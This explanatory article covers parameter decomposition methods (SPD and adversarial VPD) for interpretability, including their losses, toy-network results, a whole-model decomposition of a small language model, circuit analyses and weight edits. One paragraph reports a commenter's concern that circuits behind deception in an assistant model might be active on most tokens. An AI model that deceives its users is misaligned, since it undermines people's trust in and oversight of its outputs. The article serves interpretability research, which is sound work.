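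To determine which pieces an input needs, Bushnaq and colleagues define a subcomponent's causal importance, $g_c(x)$, as a number from 0 to 1. If it is 0, removing any amount of the subcomponent should leave the output on $x$ unchanged. If it is 1, the whole subcomponent has to stay. If it is 0.95, up to 5% can go. Each subcomponent gets a mask, $m_c$, which is the fraction of it that remains:

$$m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c,\qquad W'(x,r)=\sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^\top$$

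Here $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1, so the mask can be anything from $g_c$ to 1. The importances are correct if, for every choice of $r$, the network gives approximately the same output with the weights $W'(x,r)$ as with its real weights.

SPD cannot test infinitely many choices, so it draws each $r_c$ at random and penalises any change in the output. One draw per training step was enough, because thousands of steps test a great many combinations.

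Calculating the importances exactly would also take far too long, so SPD learns to predict them. Each subcomponent has a tiny neural network that receives one number, the dot product of the activation with $V_c$, and outputs an importance. These predictors train together with the subcomponents. On the reconstruction test alone, they could do perfectly by setting every importance to 1, which would leave the network untouched. The full loss therefore also penalises importance:

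$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPD}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}}+\beta_3\sum_{l,c}|g_c^l(x)|^p$$

The first term is the squared difference between the weights and the sum of the subcomponents. The second is the change in the output when random masks apply to every matrix at once. The third is the same change when the masks apply to one matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy signal.

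The power $p$ can be 2, which would not work for a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE could reduce a squared penalty from 1 to ½ by replacing a latent with activity 1 with two copies with activity ½ each. Splitting a subcomponent in half raises the penalty, because the network still needs both halves and each has an importance of 1.

### Removal in any combination

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is not enough to use the simpler test of removing all the unimportant pieces together and checking that the output stays the same.

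The simpler test can miss effects that cancel. Suppose a network gives the word "yes" a score, or logit, of 5 on some input. One part of the weights, A, adds 2 to this score, and another part, B, subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the score at 5, so the simpler test would accept an importance of 0 for each. But removing only A lowers the score to 3, and removing only B raises it to 7. With masks $m_A$ and $m_B$, the score is

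$$5+2\,(m_A-m_B)$$

If only A has an importance of 1, A's mask has to be 1, but B's can still fall to 0, which makes the score 7. The score stays at 5 under every permitted mask only if both parts have an importance of 1. Giving both that importance seems right, since both affect the score and might not cancel on another input.

Decompositions unrelated to the network's internal workings can also pass the simpler test. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a lookup table with one component for every data point. Each component reproduces the network's output on its own data point, and has an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. An extra component, whose importance is always 0, contains whatever is needed to make the components sum to the network's weights. The table is an extreme version of the earlier example of 99 specialist networks. Its output is always right, its sum is exact and it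 uses only one component for each data point, yet a researcher could build it without looking inside the network.

A network with a single weight shows how the stricter test excludes the lookup table. Suppose the network multiplies its input by 3 and the data has three nonzero inputs. The lookup table then has three components, each equal to 3, and a remainder of 3 − 9 = −6. On the first input, the first component alone gives the right answer. But the other parts are marked as unimportant on that input, so the test may restore any of them. Restoring only the second component makes the weight 3 + 3 = 6, which doubles the output. The table can pass only if all four parts have an importance of 1 on every input, which gives it four times the penalty of a single component equal to 3.

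The same requirement should prevent a milder kind of splitting. Suppose a layer passes on the weekday circle unchanged, which takes two subcomponents. A decomposition could lower the penalty by using seven, one for each day, and treating only Monday's as important on Monday. But Tuesday's direction overlaps with Monday's, so Tuesday's subcomponent also responds to Monday's input. When its mask leaves it in place, the output is too large and points partly towards Tuesday.

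Removal in any combination is also what should let researchers combine explanations of single inputs. Suppose the subcomponents in a set $S_1$ account for the output on one input, $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ account for the output on another, $x_2$. On $x_1$, any members of $S_2$ that are not in $S_1$ are unimportant, so they can stay at full strength without changing the output. The reverse is true on $x_2$:

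$$f(x_1\mid S_1)\approx f(x_1\mid S_1\cup S_2),\qquad f(x_2\mid S_2)\approx f(x_2\mid S_1\cup S_2)$$

The combined set therefore works for both inputs. In the lookup table, by contrast, the components for the first two inputs add up to 6 and give the wrong answer on each. With a decomposition that passes the test, researchers could in principle start with a few prompts, move on to all prompts that involve closing a bracket, and eventually cover everything the network does. This would identify the weights responsible for a behavior, but someone would still have to explain how those weights produce it.

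### Results on toy networks

In the 2025 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues tried SPD on the toy networks previously used to test APD and on some harder ones.

In the network that stores five features in two dimensions, SPD started with 20 subcomponents and used five, one for each feature. The other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The five subcomponents pointed in the same directions as the true columns of the weight matrix (an average cosine similarity of 1.000), and their average length was 99.3% of the true one. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the figures were 1.000 and 101.0%. APD's columns were too short because it penalised the size of each component's singular values. SPD penalises only importance, which does not shorten the columns.

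A new test checked the claim, made for APD, that decomposing the weights avoids feature splitting. It used this network with an extra matrix inserted in the middle that leaves the two-dimensional activation unchanged. SPD found two subcomponents for the inserted matrix, the fewest that can add up to it, and again found five for the features. In the larger version, it found ten for the inserted matrix and 40 for the features. APD failed on these networks.

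SPD's results were less clear-cut for the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. SPD divided the layer's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each function, much as APD had. But it divided the output matrix into 50 subcomponents that tended to be important together, which suggests that the matrix is a single mechanism of rank 50. APD had found about 100 separate mechanisms in the output matrix.

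Bushnaq and colleagues did not know beforehand which answer to expect. They think SPD's answer is right and attribute APD's to a poorly chosen number of active components. They say SPD reproduces the network's computation more cleanly and agrees better with theoretical work unpublished at the time. This is plausible, but it means they judged the output matrix partly by the results of the method they were testing. The earlier doubt about whether this network computes in superposition also applies here.

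When the penalty on importance was too strong, SPD could produce something like APD's answer, splitting the output matrix into roughly one piece per function. The researchers later found that this happened mainly because their software allowed slightly negative masks. The forum post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which announced the 2026 paper of the same title, calls this a "math bug".

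Two more networks spread the neurons over two and three MLP layers. SPD found pieces for all 100 functions in the two-layer network and all 102 in the three-layer network, with weights in every layer, while APD had struggled with more than two layers. However, SPD's results depended on the random seed. In the two-layer network, the pieces made the neurons contribute slightly too much to each function, and the researchers could not explain why.

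The researchers give several reasons why SPD is easier to train than APD. SPD doesn't require them to specify the number of active components. They still have to set the strength of the importance penalty, but they found training much less sensitive to that setting. Every subcomponent can also learn from almost every input, even those where its importance is 0. APD updated only the components it selected, so training could not correct one that was wrongly left out. The removal test also avoids the errors of gradients, which underestimate a component's effect when attention is saturated.

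### Searching for the worst removal

Random masks worked on toy networks but were not strict enough for language models. They test average behavior, so they can miss failures that require an unlikely combination of mask values. Suppose the output goes wrong only when ten particular unimportant subcomponents are all below a tenth of their full strength. Random masks would produce that combination about once in ten billion draws.

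The 2026 paper therefore introduces adversarial Parameter Decomposition, abbreviated VPD because APD was already the name of another method. It adds an adversary that searches for the combination of ablations that most changes the network's predictions. In each training step, the adversary adjusts the values of $r$ by gradient ascent, moving them in the direction that most increases the difference between the masked network's predictions and the original's. It clips any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1. Training then changes the subcomponents and their predicted importances to reduce that difference. The adversary cannot remove any part of a subcomponent with an importance of 1, so training can limit the difference by raising a subcomponent's predicted importance. As Goodfire's *Paper Summary* points out, the search tests both the subcomponents and the predictions about them.

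After training without the adversary, Bushnaq and colleagues could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random. They also found the adversary important for identifying which pieces mattered in attribution graphs. They think this casts doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, which remove parts at random or look for the largest set of parts they can remove together.

Testing against an unlimited adversary would be too strict, however. In a network with superposition, unused circuits still add a little noise. Suppose 400 unused circuits each raise or lower a logit by 0.01, with random signs. Their effects mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.2. But an adversary can remove the roughly 200 circuits that lower the logit and keep the rest, for a total of about 2. Many of these circuits would count as important under the strict definition, although the network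 is hardly using them.

The researchers want the adversary to find faults that affect many inputs, not to exploit the noise on one. They give the example of editing a model to erase some of its knowledge of biology. The edit removes the same subcomponents on every input and is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated prompt. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same values of $r$ for all the texts in a batch.

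Training uses a version of the search that needs less compute. The adversary has separate values for each place in the batch, but these carry over from one batch to the next and are updated only three times per batch. The text in each place changes with every batch, which limits how closely the values can fit any one text. This search may not find the worst masks, so evaluation starts a new one with more steps.

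Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness is enough. They suggest requiring robustness to the removals that people are likely to make when they study or edit a model. That is sensible for editing, but it weakens the argument for combining explanations, because people who combine more and more pieces may eventually reach a combination that nobody has tested.

VPD also replaces SPD's tiny importance predictors with a single transformer, which reads the activations entering every weight matrix at every token. This helps because whether a computation matters can depend on what later layers do with it, or on later tokens. Based on the dimensions in the paper, the predictor has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the language model being decomposed.

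Such a powerful encoder would be a concern in an SAE because it might extract features that the network itself could not. In the 2025 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues treat this as less of a concern for SPD, because the predictor only proposes which pieces can be removed, and the removal test checks its proposals. But the test is only as good as the search for damaging masks, so the larger predictor makes a strong adversary more important.

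### The remainder and the five losses

SPD's subcomponents add up only approximately to the network's weights. VPD makes the sum exact by including whatever is left over as an extra component for each matrix:

$$\Delta^l=W^l-\sum_c U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^\top$$

This remainder always has an importance of 0, so both the random masks and the adversary can remove any amount of it. It should therefore contain nothing that affects the output. But the remainder can have a high rank, so it could still contain complicated computations that the masks fail to expose. VPD also penalises its size for this reason.

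Another new penalty deals with rank-one pieces that do more than one job. Suppose two unrelated circuits read the directions $V_A$ and $V_B$ and write the same direction, $U$. Together they still have rank one:

$$UV_A^\top+UV_B^\top=U(V_A+V_B)^\top$$

The importance penalty gives no reason to separate two circuits that never matter on the same token. If each matters on 100 tokens, one combined piece is important on 200 tokens, the same total as two separate pieces that are important on 100 each. In a theoretical network that Bushnaq and colleagues cite, 64 circuits of rank one could end up as only eight pieces in this way. They also saw signs of the problem in practice, where some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the activation pointed strongly along the direction they read or strongly against it.

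The new penalty grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a piece matters. If importances are all 0 or 1, and piece $c$ matters on $s_c$ tokens in a batch, the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_c s_c\,\log_2(1+s_c)$$

In the example, the penalty is 200 × log₂ 201, or about 1,530, for the combined piece and 2 × 100 × log₂ 101, or about 1,332, for the two separate pieces, so separating them lowers the penalty. The Google DeepMind team had a similar aim when it penalized very frequent latents in its SAEs.

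Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula mostly by trial and error, but they also offer a theoretical reason for it. If each number in a subcomponent is stored with $b$ bits, the rounding error is proportional to $2^{-b}$. If the damage on each token where the subcomponent matters is proportional to the $n$-th power of that error, the total damage is proportional to $s_c\,2^{-nb}$. Keeping the total below a fixed limit requires $b$ to grow as $(\log_2 s_c)/n$. Frequently used subcomponents therefore need more precision and have longer descriptions.

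VPD's full loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight in the main language-model run |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the adversary's masks | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | The total importance of all pieces on each token | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | The frequent use of the same piece | 0.0001 |
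| Remainder | The squared size of Δ | 10,000,000 |

The last weight is so large because the loss it multiplies is tiny, about 0.0000024 by the end of training. Random masks remain useful because they keep training from stalling early and from neglecting ordinary cases in favour of the worst ones. VPD applies them to a random set of matrices each time, which replaces SPD's separate test of one matrix at a time.

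The two minimality losses raise each importance to a power that falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 therefore counts as 0.01 at the start but about 0.4 at the end. The higher power makes training easier, while the lower one comes closer to counting the pieces in use.

### Grouping pieces into components

A mechanism may need more than one rank-one piece. In the toy networks, copying a two-dimensional activation took two subcomponents, and a function spread over three layers took one in each layer. The researchers could group those pieces by inspection because they knew what the networks did. For language models, the 2026 paper introduces a clustering algorithm that uses almost the same description length as APD:

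$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\,\big(\log_2k+\alpha\,r_i\big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which group $i$ matters, and $r_i$ is the group's total rank. A group matters on a token if any of its members has an importance above 0.01 there. As in APD, $\alpha$ controls how finely the method divides the network.

The algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. It picks the pair somewhat randomly, usually from those that would lower the objective most, because always taking the best pair can lead to a poor grouping later. It continues until one group remains, and the researchers then go back to the point where further merging stopped lowering the objective.

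For two pieces that matter equally often, merging pays if

$$\alpha<\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2k}{2}$$

where $q$ is the chance that one matters on a token where the other does. With 10,000 groups and an $\alpha$ of 8, the algorithm would merge them if $q$ were above about 55%. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully, and they seldom used the clusters, because most subcomponents already made sense individually. So the units they actually study are mostly rank-one pieces of single matrices, not complete mechanisms.

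The algorithm also groups pieces based only on whether they matter on the same token, which is a serious limitation for attention. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later says "Ada", the head attends from the second "Ada" to "Lovelace". This depends on a piece of the query matrix that matters at the second "Ada" and a matching piece of the key matrix that matters at "Lovelace". Each piece is useless without the other, but they may never matter on the same token, so the algorithm has no basis for grouping them.

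Clustering after training also makes the removal test stricter than it needs to be. In the earlier example, A added 2 to a logit and B subtracted 2, so both had to count as important. If they belonged to a single component, one mask would apply to both, so the score would stay at 5 for any mask and the component would count as unimportant. VPD may therefore count more of the network as in use than a decomposition into complete components would. The researchers do not know how much this matters in practice, but they suggest later methods could form the groups during training.

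### Use, rank and frequency

In SPD and VPD, a network uses a parameter component on a given input if removing it, perhaps along with unimportant components, would change the final output. This criterion is much more exact than the interpretability of a latent, but it does not always match what people mean by "use".

Suppose two parts of a network can each produce the right answer alone, and having both makes no difference. One part can then have an importance of 1 and the other 0, or the reverse, and the output will stay the same under every permitted removal. Training will favour one of these assignments over marking both parts as important, but the definition does not determine which. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a related complication in the 2025 paper. Networks sometimes compensate for damage, so a part can have a high importance even though removing it alone would not change the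 output.

A later layer can also suppress the effect of a piece that responds strongly to an activation. The piece may then have low importance, but a researcher would still want to see it to find out which possible answers the network computed but did not output. In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also report how strongly each piece responds to the activation, whether or not the response affects the output.

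The other new assumption is that rank and frequency are good measures of simplicity, but they can easily be wrong. A matrix that copies a 768-dimensional activation has rank 768, even though "copy the input" is a very short description of what it does. Conversely, the two circuits that share an output direction have a combined rank of one, so the frequency penalty was necessary. The researchers call these measures proxies and say they have no general way to measure how simple a piece's computation is.

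A commenter on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* questioned the reliance on pieces that matter on only a few tokens. The commenter's concern was that in a model trained to act as an assistant, the circuits behind deception might be active much of the time, and those would be the most important to find. The reply was that VPD can find pieces in use almost constantly, and had found a pair that makes attention layers attend to the previous token. But it would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if the network used all of them on every token.

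## Parameter components found in language models

Before 2026, researchers had tried parameter decomposition mostly on toy networks. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) cite one earlier study that used Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) to find induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy version of the induction task, and to decompose a single layer of GPT-2 Small. That study did not test the components by removing them in the most damaging combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole language model using adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which trains against such combinations.

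The model is very small by current standards, with 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six attention heads. It was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text and code. The researchers decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of the parameters. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens.

### A model in 38,912 pieces

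VPD started with 38,912 rank-one subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were in use, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. An average token needed 205, about 2% of those in use. The last layer needed the most, 92 per token, and layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0) needed the fewest, 19. The query matrix in layer 1 is 768 by 768 and could have needed hundreds of rank-one subcomponents, but only 15 were in use.

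Bushnaq and colleagues tested how much of the model's ability the subcomponents account for by running it with various sets of masks and measuring its loss on new text. All the versions below leave out the remainder, the part of each matrix that the subcomponents do not cover.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
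| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A rise from 2.71 to 3.02 means that this probability is typically about 27% lower.

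The last column, "Pretraining compute recovered", gives the share of its total training compute that the original model had used when its loss fell to that of the decomposed version. With random masks, for instance, the decomposed model is about as good as the original was 27% of the way through training. Because the loss falls slowly near the end of training, the measure exaggerates small differences there, and an increase in loss of only 0.01 lowers the share by almost 18 percentage points.

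In the table, removing all the "unimportant" subcomponents raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so together they matter a little. Random masks do less damage because they leave each unimportant subcomponent at half strength on average. VPD also trains on random masks but not on versions that keep only the important subcomponents. The researchers say they could have made those versions almost perfect by adding them to the training loss, but this would not have shown that the decomposition captured more of the computation.

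VPD's developers know of only one other method with a published figure for compute recovered. Replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) of 16 million latents recovered 10%, while VPD recovers 8% to 27% when decomposing a whole model. VPD's large apparent advantage is uncertain because the two models differ enormously in size and the comparison assumes that both used their training compute about equally efficiently.

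### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model, replaced all four MLP layers at once, and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active units. The units are hard to compare fairly because a cross-layer latent writes to several layers, while VPD needs subcomponents in two matrices for each MLP layer. The researchers therefore counted active units per module, active units per reconstructed MLP output, and the total number of parameters in the active units. VPD had the better trade-off on all three measures.

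But the test measured the model's final output, which put these transcoders at a disadvantage because they had been trained to match each MLP layer separately, while VPD trains on the final output. When the transcoders were trained with VPD's kind of objective, in an experiment described in an appendix, VPD's lead disappeared.

These transcoders were trained under different conditions. With "clean" inputs, each transcoder receives the original model's activations, even when other transcoders have replaced earlier layers. With "error-propagating" inputs, it receives the earlier transcoders' outputs, including their errors. In a third version, only one layer is replaced at a time. The table gives the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders and for VPD.

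| Method | Same conditions as in training | Different conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with propagated errors |
| Transcoders, propagated errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
| Transcoders, one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four inserted |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 in all three conditions | |

The best transcoders beat VPD in the conditions they were trained for but did far worse in others. A transcoder that copied its MLP layer perfectly would do equally well in every condition. The researchers conclude that the transcoders with propagated errors had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, which would make them a poor guide to what each layer does.

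VPD's consistency counts in its favour, though it partly reflects how VPD is trained. Each training step masks a random selection of matrices, so the training already includes conditions similar to all three. The researchers acknowledge this, but they give more weight to the fact that a masked model still uses the original model's weights and nonlinearities.

The researchers used intruder detection to compare how easy the units are to understand. A language model sees several passages that activate a unit and one that does not, and has to pick out the odd one. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. If the activating passages have something in common, the intruder should be easy to spot. For VPD, they counted a subcomponent as active when it had causal importance, and chose intruders with a similar density of activity.

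VPD's scores were about as good as those of transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than those of transcoders trained on the final output. This result depended on ignoring importances below 0.1, which greatly improved VPD's scores. The threshold seems reasonable, since dropping the subcomponents below it raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. But a good score shows only that the passages have something in common, not what the subcomponent does with them.

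### Larger dictionaries and new seeds

The removal test should prevent VPD from splitting one mechanism into many narrow pieces. The researchers tested this by training VPD with half, one, two and four times as many subcomponents as in the main run. Across this eightfold range, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and the sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. (This count includes subcomponents active at least once per million tokens; the earlier figure of 9,972 used a different criterion.) When the researchers enlarged the transcoders' dictionaries from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion.

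A steady component count is good evidence that VPD does not simply use all the capacity available to it. The researchers report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, including a two-layer model of simple stories.

They also looked for splitting directly, by comparing the directions that units write to in small and large dictionaries. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one match in the large one with a cosine similarity above 0.5. For VPD's smallest and largest runs, the figure was 2.7%. This second test is less persuasive because a subcomponent with no match at all also counts as not having split, and VPD's subcomponents often differ between runs.

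To measure this, the researchers ran each method with five random seeds, matched each unit to the most similar unit in another run, and averaged the similarities (results in the appendix).

| Units compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder latents, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder latents, trained layer by layer | 0.61 |
| Directions that VPD subcomponents read | 0.52 |
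| Directions that VPD subcomponents write | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder latents, trained on the output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder latents, trained on the output | 0.35 |
| VPD components, after clustering | 0.32 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |

Whole subcomponents score low partly because both of their directions have to match. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions, and 0.52 × 0.48 is about 0.25. Whole subcomponents had a similarity of about 0.01 before training, so training produces some agreement. But the proposed unit is the whole subcomponent, and by this measure subcomponents from two runs of VPD are much less similar than latents from two runs of an ordinary transcoder.

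VPD finds a similar number of subcomponents each time, but the subcomponents themselves vary. Critics of SAEs have treated this kind of disagreement as a serious fault, and the same standard should apply to VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues are "uncertain how much emphasis to put on these similarities" and suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, all faithful to how it computes. If so, a particular subcomponent is one of several valid descriptions of the network's weights, and there is no single list of mechanisms to find.

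### Attention spread over several heads

Interpretability researchers have usually treated the attention head as the unit of an attention layer. A subcomponent of a query or key matrix can span all the heads in its layer, because the matrix contains the weights for all of them. In layer 1, every query and key subcomponent in use had weights in more than one head.

The decomposition also splits each attention score into parts. For head $h$, the query and key matrices are sums of subcomponents:

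$$W_Q^h=\sum_c U_{Q,c}^h V_{Q,c}^\top,\qquad W_K^h=\sum_{c'}U_{K,c'}^h V_{K,c'}^\top$$

The score that decides how much a token at position $t$ attends to an earlier one at position $t'$ is the dot product of a query and a key, so multiplying out the two sums gives one term for each pair of subcomponents:

$$Z^h_{t,t'}=\sum_{c,c'}\big(V_{Q,c}^\top x_t\big)\;\Big[(U_{Q,c}^h)^\top R_\tau\,U_{K,c'}^h\Big]\;\big(V_{K,c'}^\top x_{t'}\big)$$

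The first factor measures how strongly the attending token's activation $x_t$ lies along the direction that the query subcomponent reads. The last factor does the same for the earlier token and the key subcomponent. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance $\tau$ between the tokens, which this model encodes by rotating queries and keys relative to each other ($R_\tau$).

Suppose the first factor is 3, the last is 2, and the middle one is 0.5 for neighbouring tokens but 0.05 for tokens 20 positions apart. The pair then adds 3 to the score for the previous token and 0.3 to the score for the distant one. If nothing else differed, the head would give the previous token about 15 times as much attention as the distant one.

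Query subcomponent 316 is important on 96.7% of tokens and key subcomponent 329 on 99.8%, so the pair is in use almost constantly. In several heads, the pair's middle factor is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Researchers would normally call head 1 of layer 1 the previous-token head, since it puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but the same pair also directs other heads in the layer to recent tokens.

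The researchers tested this by removing query subcomponents one at a time. Removing subcomponent 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect. So someone who studied only head 1 would find the most obvious part of the behaviour and miss the rest. The directions the heads read from recent tokens overlap about as little as random ones would, which suggests that the heads pick up rather different information, but Bushnaq and colleagues consider this evidence weak.

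Query subcomponent 316 takes part in a second behaviour with key subcomponent 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common linking words. It is important on 16% of tokens. This pair makes heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that vary by head. Head 1 contributes to both behaviours, each of which involves several heads.

A third case shows why the researchers track both causal importance and how strongly a subcomponent responds. Query subcomponent 308 responds strongly to most forms of verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually causally important only after "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a problem". This is because a query has no effect without a matching key, and the two matching key subcomponents respond mainly to those words. The mechanism is crude in that a verb late in a passage can attend to an unrelated "it" in an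 earlier sentence.

Kamath and colleagues' method splits attention scores into pairs of latents, whereas VPD divides the matrices, so its pieces apply to every prompt and to all the heads in a layer. VPD does not by itself explain what the attention is for. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that information about the last boundary helps the model close brackets, which they examined separately.

### Closing a bracket

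Given the text `< u , v`, the model predicts `>` with a probability of 0.547. To find out how, the researchers built an attribution graph of the subcomponents involved. For a source subcomponent $c'$ and a later one $c$, the strength of the connection is

$$\text{attr}(c'\to c)=\left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*}a_{c'}\,g_{c'}$$

where $a$ is how strongly each subcomponent responds and $g_{c'}$ is the source's causal importance. The asterisk means that the gradient ignores any path through another subcomponent, so the result covers only direct effects.

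Most prompts use hundreds of subcomponents, many of them unrelated to the prediction being studied. The researchers therefore learned new importances for this one prompt. They rewarded a high probability for `>`, penalised the number of important subcomponents, and required the prediction to hold under both random and adversarial removal of the others. This left 158 subcomponents.

In layer 1, the two behaviours described above both help move information about the opening bracket from `<` to `v`. The graph includes query 316 at `v` and keys 329 and 119 at `<`. Some of the value subcomponents that carry this information respond to brackets and other delimiters in general, and three respond mainly to angle brackets.

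The two attention layers work partly in sequence, because the result from layer 1 affects what the model attends to in layer 2. Output subcomponents from layer 1, including one that is active while an angle bracket remains open, feed two query subcomponents at `v`. These queries match key subcomponents at `<` that respond to opening delimiters. Layer 2 then moves more information about the bracket's type to `v`, and MLP subcomponents in layers 2 and 3 specifically raise the score of `>`.

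Removing pieces from the original model supports much of this account:

| Removed from the model | Probability of `>` |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| Attention outputs in layer 1 | 0.015 |
| Attention outputs in layer 2 | 0.020 |
| Attention outputs in layer 3, except one | 0.498 |
| Main MLP subcomponent in layer 3 | 0.158 |
| Main MLP subcomponent in layer 2 | 0.243 |
| Both of these MLP subcomponents | 0.046 |

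Without the layer 2 attention outputs, the probability of a round closing bracket rises from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicts a bracket but without the information about which kind. The exception in layer 3 is a subcomponent that seems to set the general size of the activations. Removing it destroys the prediction, probably for reasons mostly unrelated to brackets.

The mechanism acts before the comma and the second letter appear. After `< u`, the model already ranks `>` first, with a probability of 0.119. It does not predict `>` right after the comma.

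### What weaker tests leave out

For comparison, the researchers repeated the search, requiring only that the prediction survive when everything outside the graph was removed at once. This left just 14 subcomponents. The model still predicted `>` with only those 14 in place, but the prediction failed completely under adversarial removal.

The smaller graph is easier to read and picks out some of the main pathways, but it badly underestimates how much of the model takes part. The most convincing evidence does not depend on the adversary. With only the subcomponents in the larger graph active, removing the layer 1 attention outputs left the probability of `>` at about 1, but removing them from the full model reduced it to 0.015. Switching off everything else at once would therefore make these outputs look unnecessary, even though the full model depends on them.

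The same thing happened with the prompt "The princess lost", after which the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Adversarial pruning kept 150 subcomponents and the weaker test kept six. In one of two pathways, attention in layer 3 carries information about the princess's gender to the next token. In the other, MLP subcomponents respond to the verb "lost" and promote a pronoun. With only the six subcomponents in place, the probability of "her" was 0.895, higher than in the full model, but under adversarial removal it fell below 0.0005. Pruning with random masks kept 14 subcomponents, and the probability under adversarial removal was again below 0.0005.

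The small graph scores higher than the full model because it omits subcomponents that favour other words, along with others that counteract them. Its six subcomponents are enough to produce "her" on their own, but they do not explain why the full model predicts "her" over other words.

If Bushnaq and colleagues are right that most other methods for finding subnetworks share this problem, many published circuits are sufficient for a behaviour but leave out much of what the network actually uses. This concern applies less directly to attribution graphs from cross-layer transcoders, which researchers prune by calculated influence.

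The exact numbers of subcomponents are not very reliable. The researchers penalized size more heavily in the weaker test, by a factor of two for the bracket prompt and about eleven for the princess prompt, and that alone would make those graphs smaller. The adversary in these experiments also took only four steps to search for damaging masks, but it still reduced the probability of "her" in the 150-subcomponent graph to 0.443. A longer search might show that more subcomponents are needed. The researchers acknowledge that even this graph does not capture all the relevant computation.

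### Editing the weights

A decomposition of the weights should let researchers change one behaviour by changing the component responsible for it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with "o" after the opening colon. Replacing the token after every colon would not work, because colons have many other uses.

They found six subcomponents in the second MLP matrix of layer 2 that respond specifically to the first character of an emoticon. They chose one, with read direction $V$ and write direction $U$, and changed what it writes:

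$$W'=W-\Big(U+\alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o\rVert}\Big)V^\top$$

Here $u_o$ is the direction that raises the score of "o" in the output, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The formula replaces the old subcomponent with a new one that has the same read direction. The sign is negative because this subcomponent's response to emoticons happens to be negative, so the two minus signs cancel.

The edit made "o" more likely, as intended. The researchers compared it with LoRA fine-tuning of the same matrix, measuring unwanted changes on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and on other text from the whole dataset. A LoRA trained on ten examples caused less unwanted change near emoticons than the edit did, but more in the wider text. One trained on 947 examples caused less in both.

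So the edit is less effective than ordinary fine-tuning when there is plenty of data. The researchers also call the example "cherry picked", because they chose a task for which the model had a few dedicated subcomponents. But they used the first editing technique they tried, and it required no training examples beyond those already used for the decomposition. They measured success only on tokens where the chosen subcomponent is important, so an emoticon handled by one of the other five would not have counted as a failure.

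One of the researchers later tried a more restricted kind of editing for a hackathon, using the same model and decomposition. He wanted to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. He fine-tuned only the strength of existing subcomponents, not their directions, starting with 16 related to German. This worked, but it often ruined the model's predictions of French, Spanish and Italian too. He had mistakenly set up the training to protect only English text. According to the automatic labels, most of the 16 subcomponents responded to foreign languages in general, which could help explain the damage.

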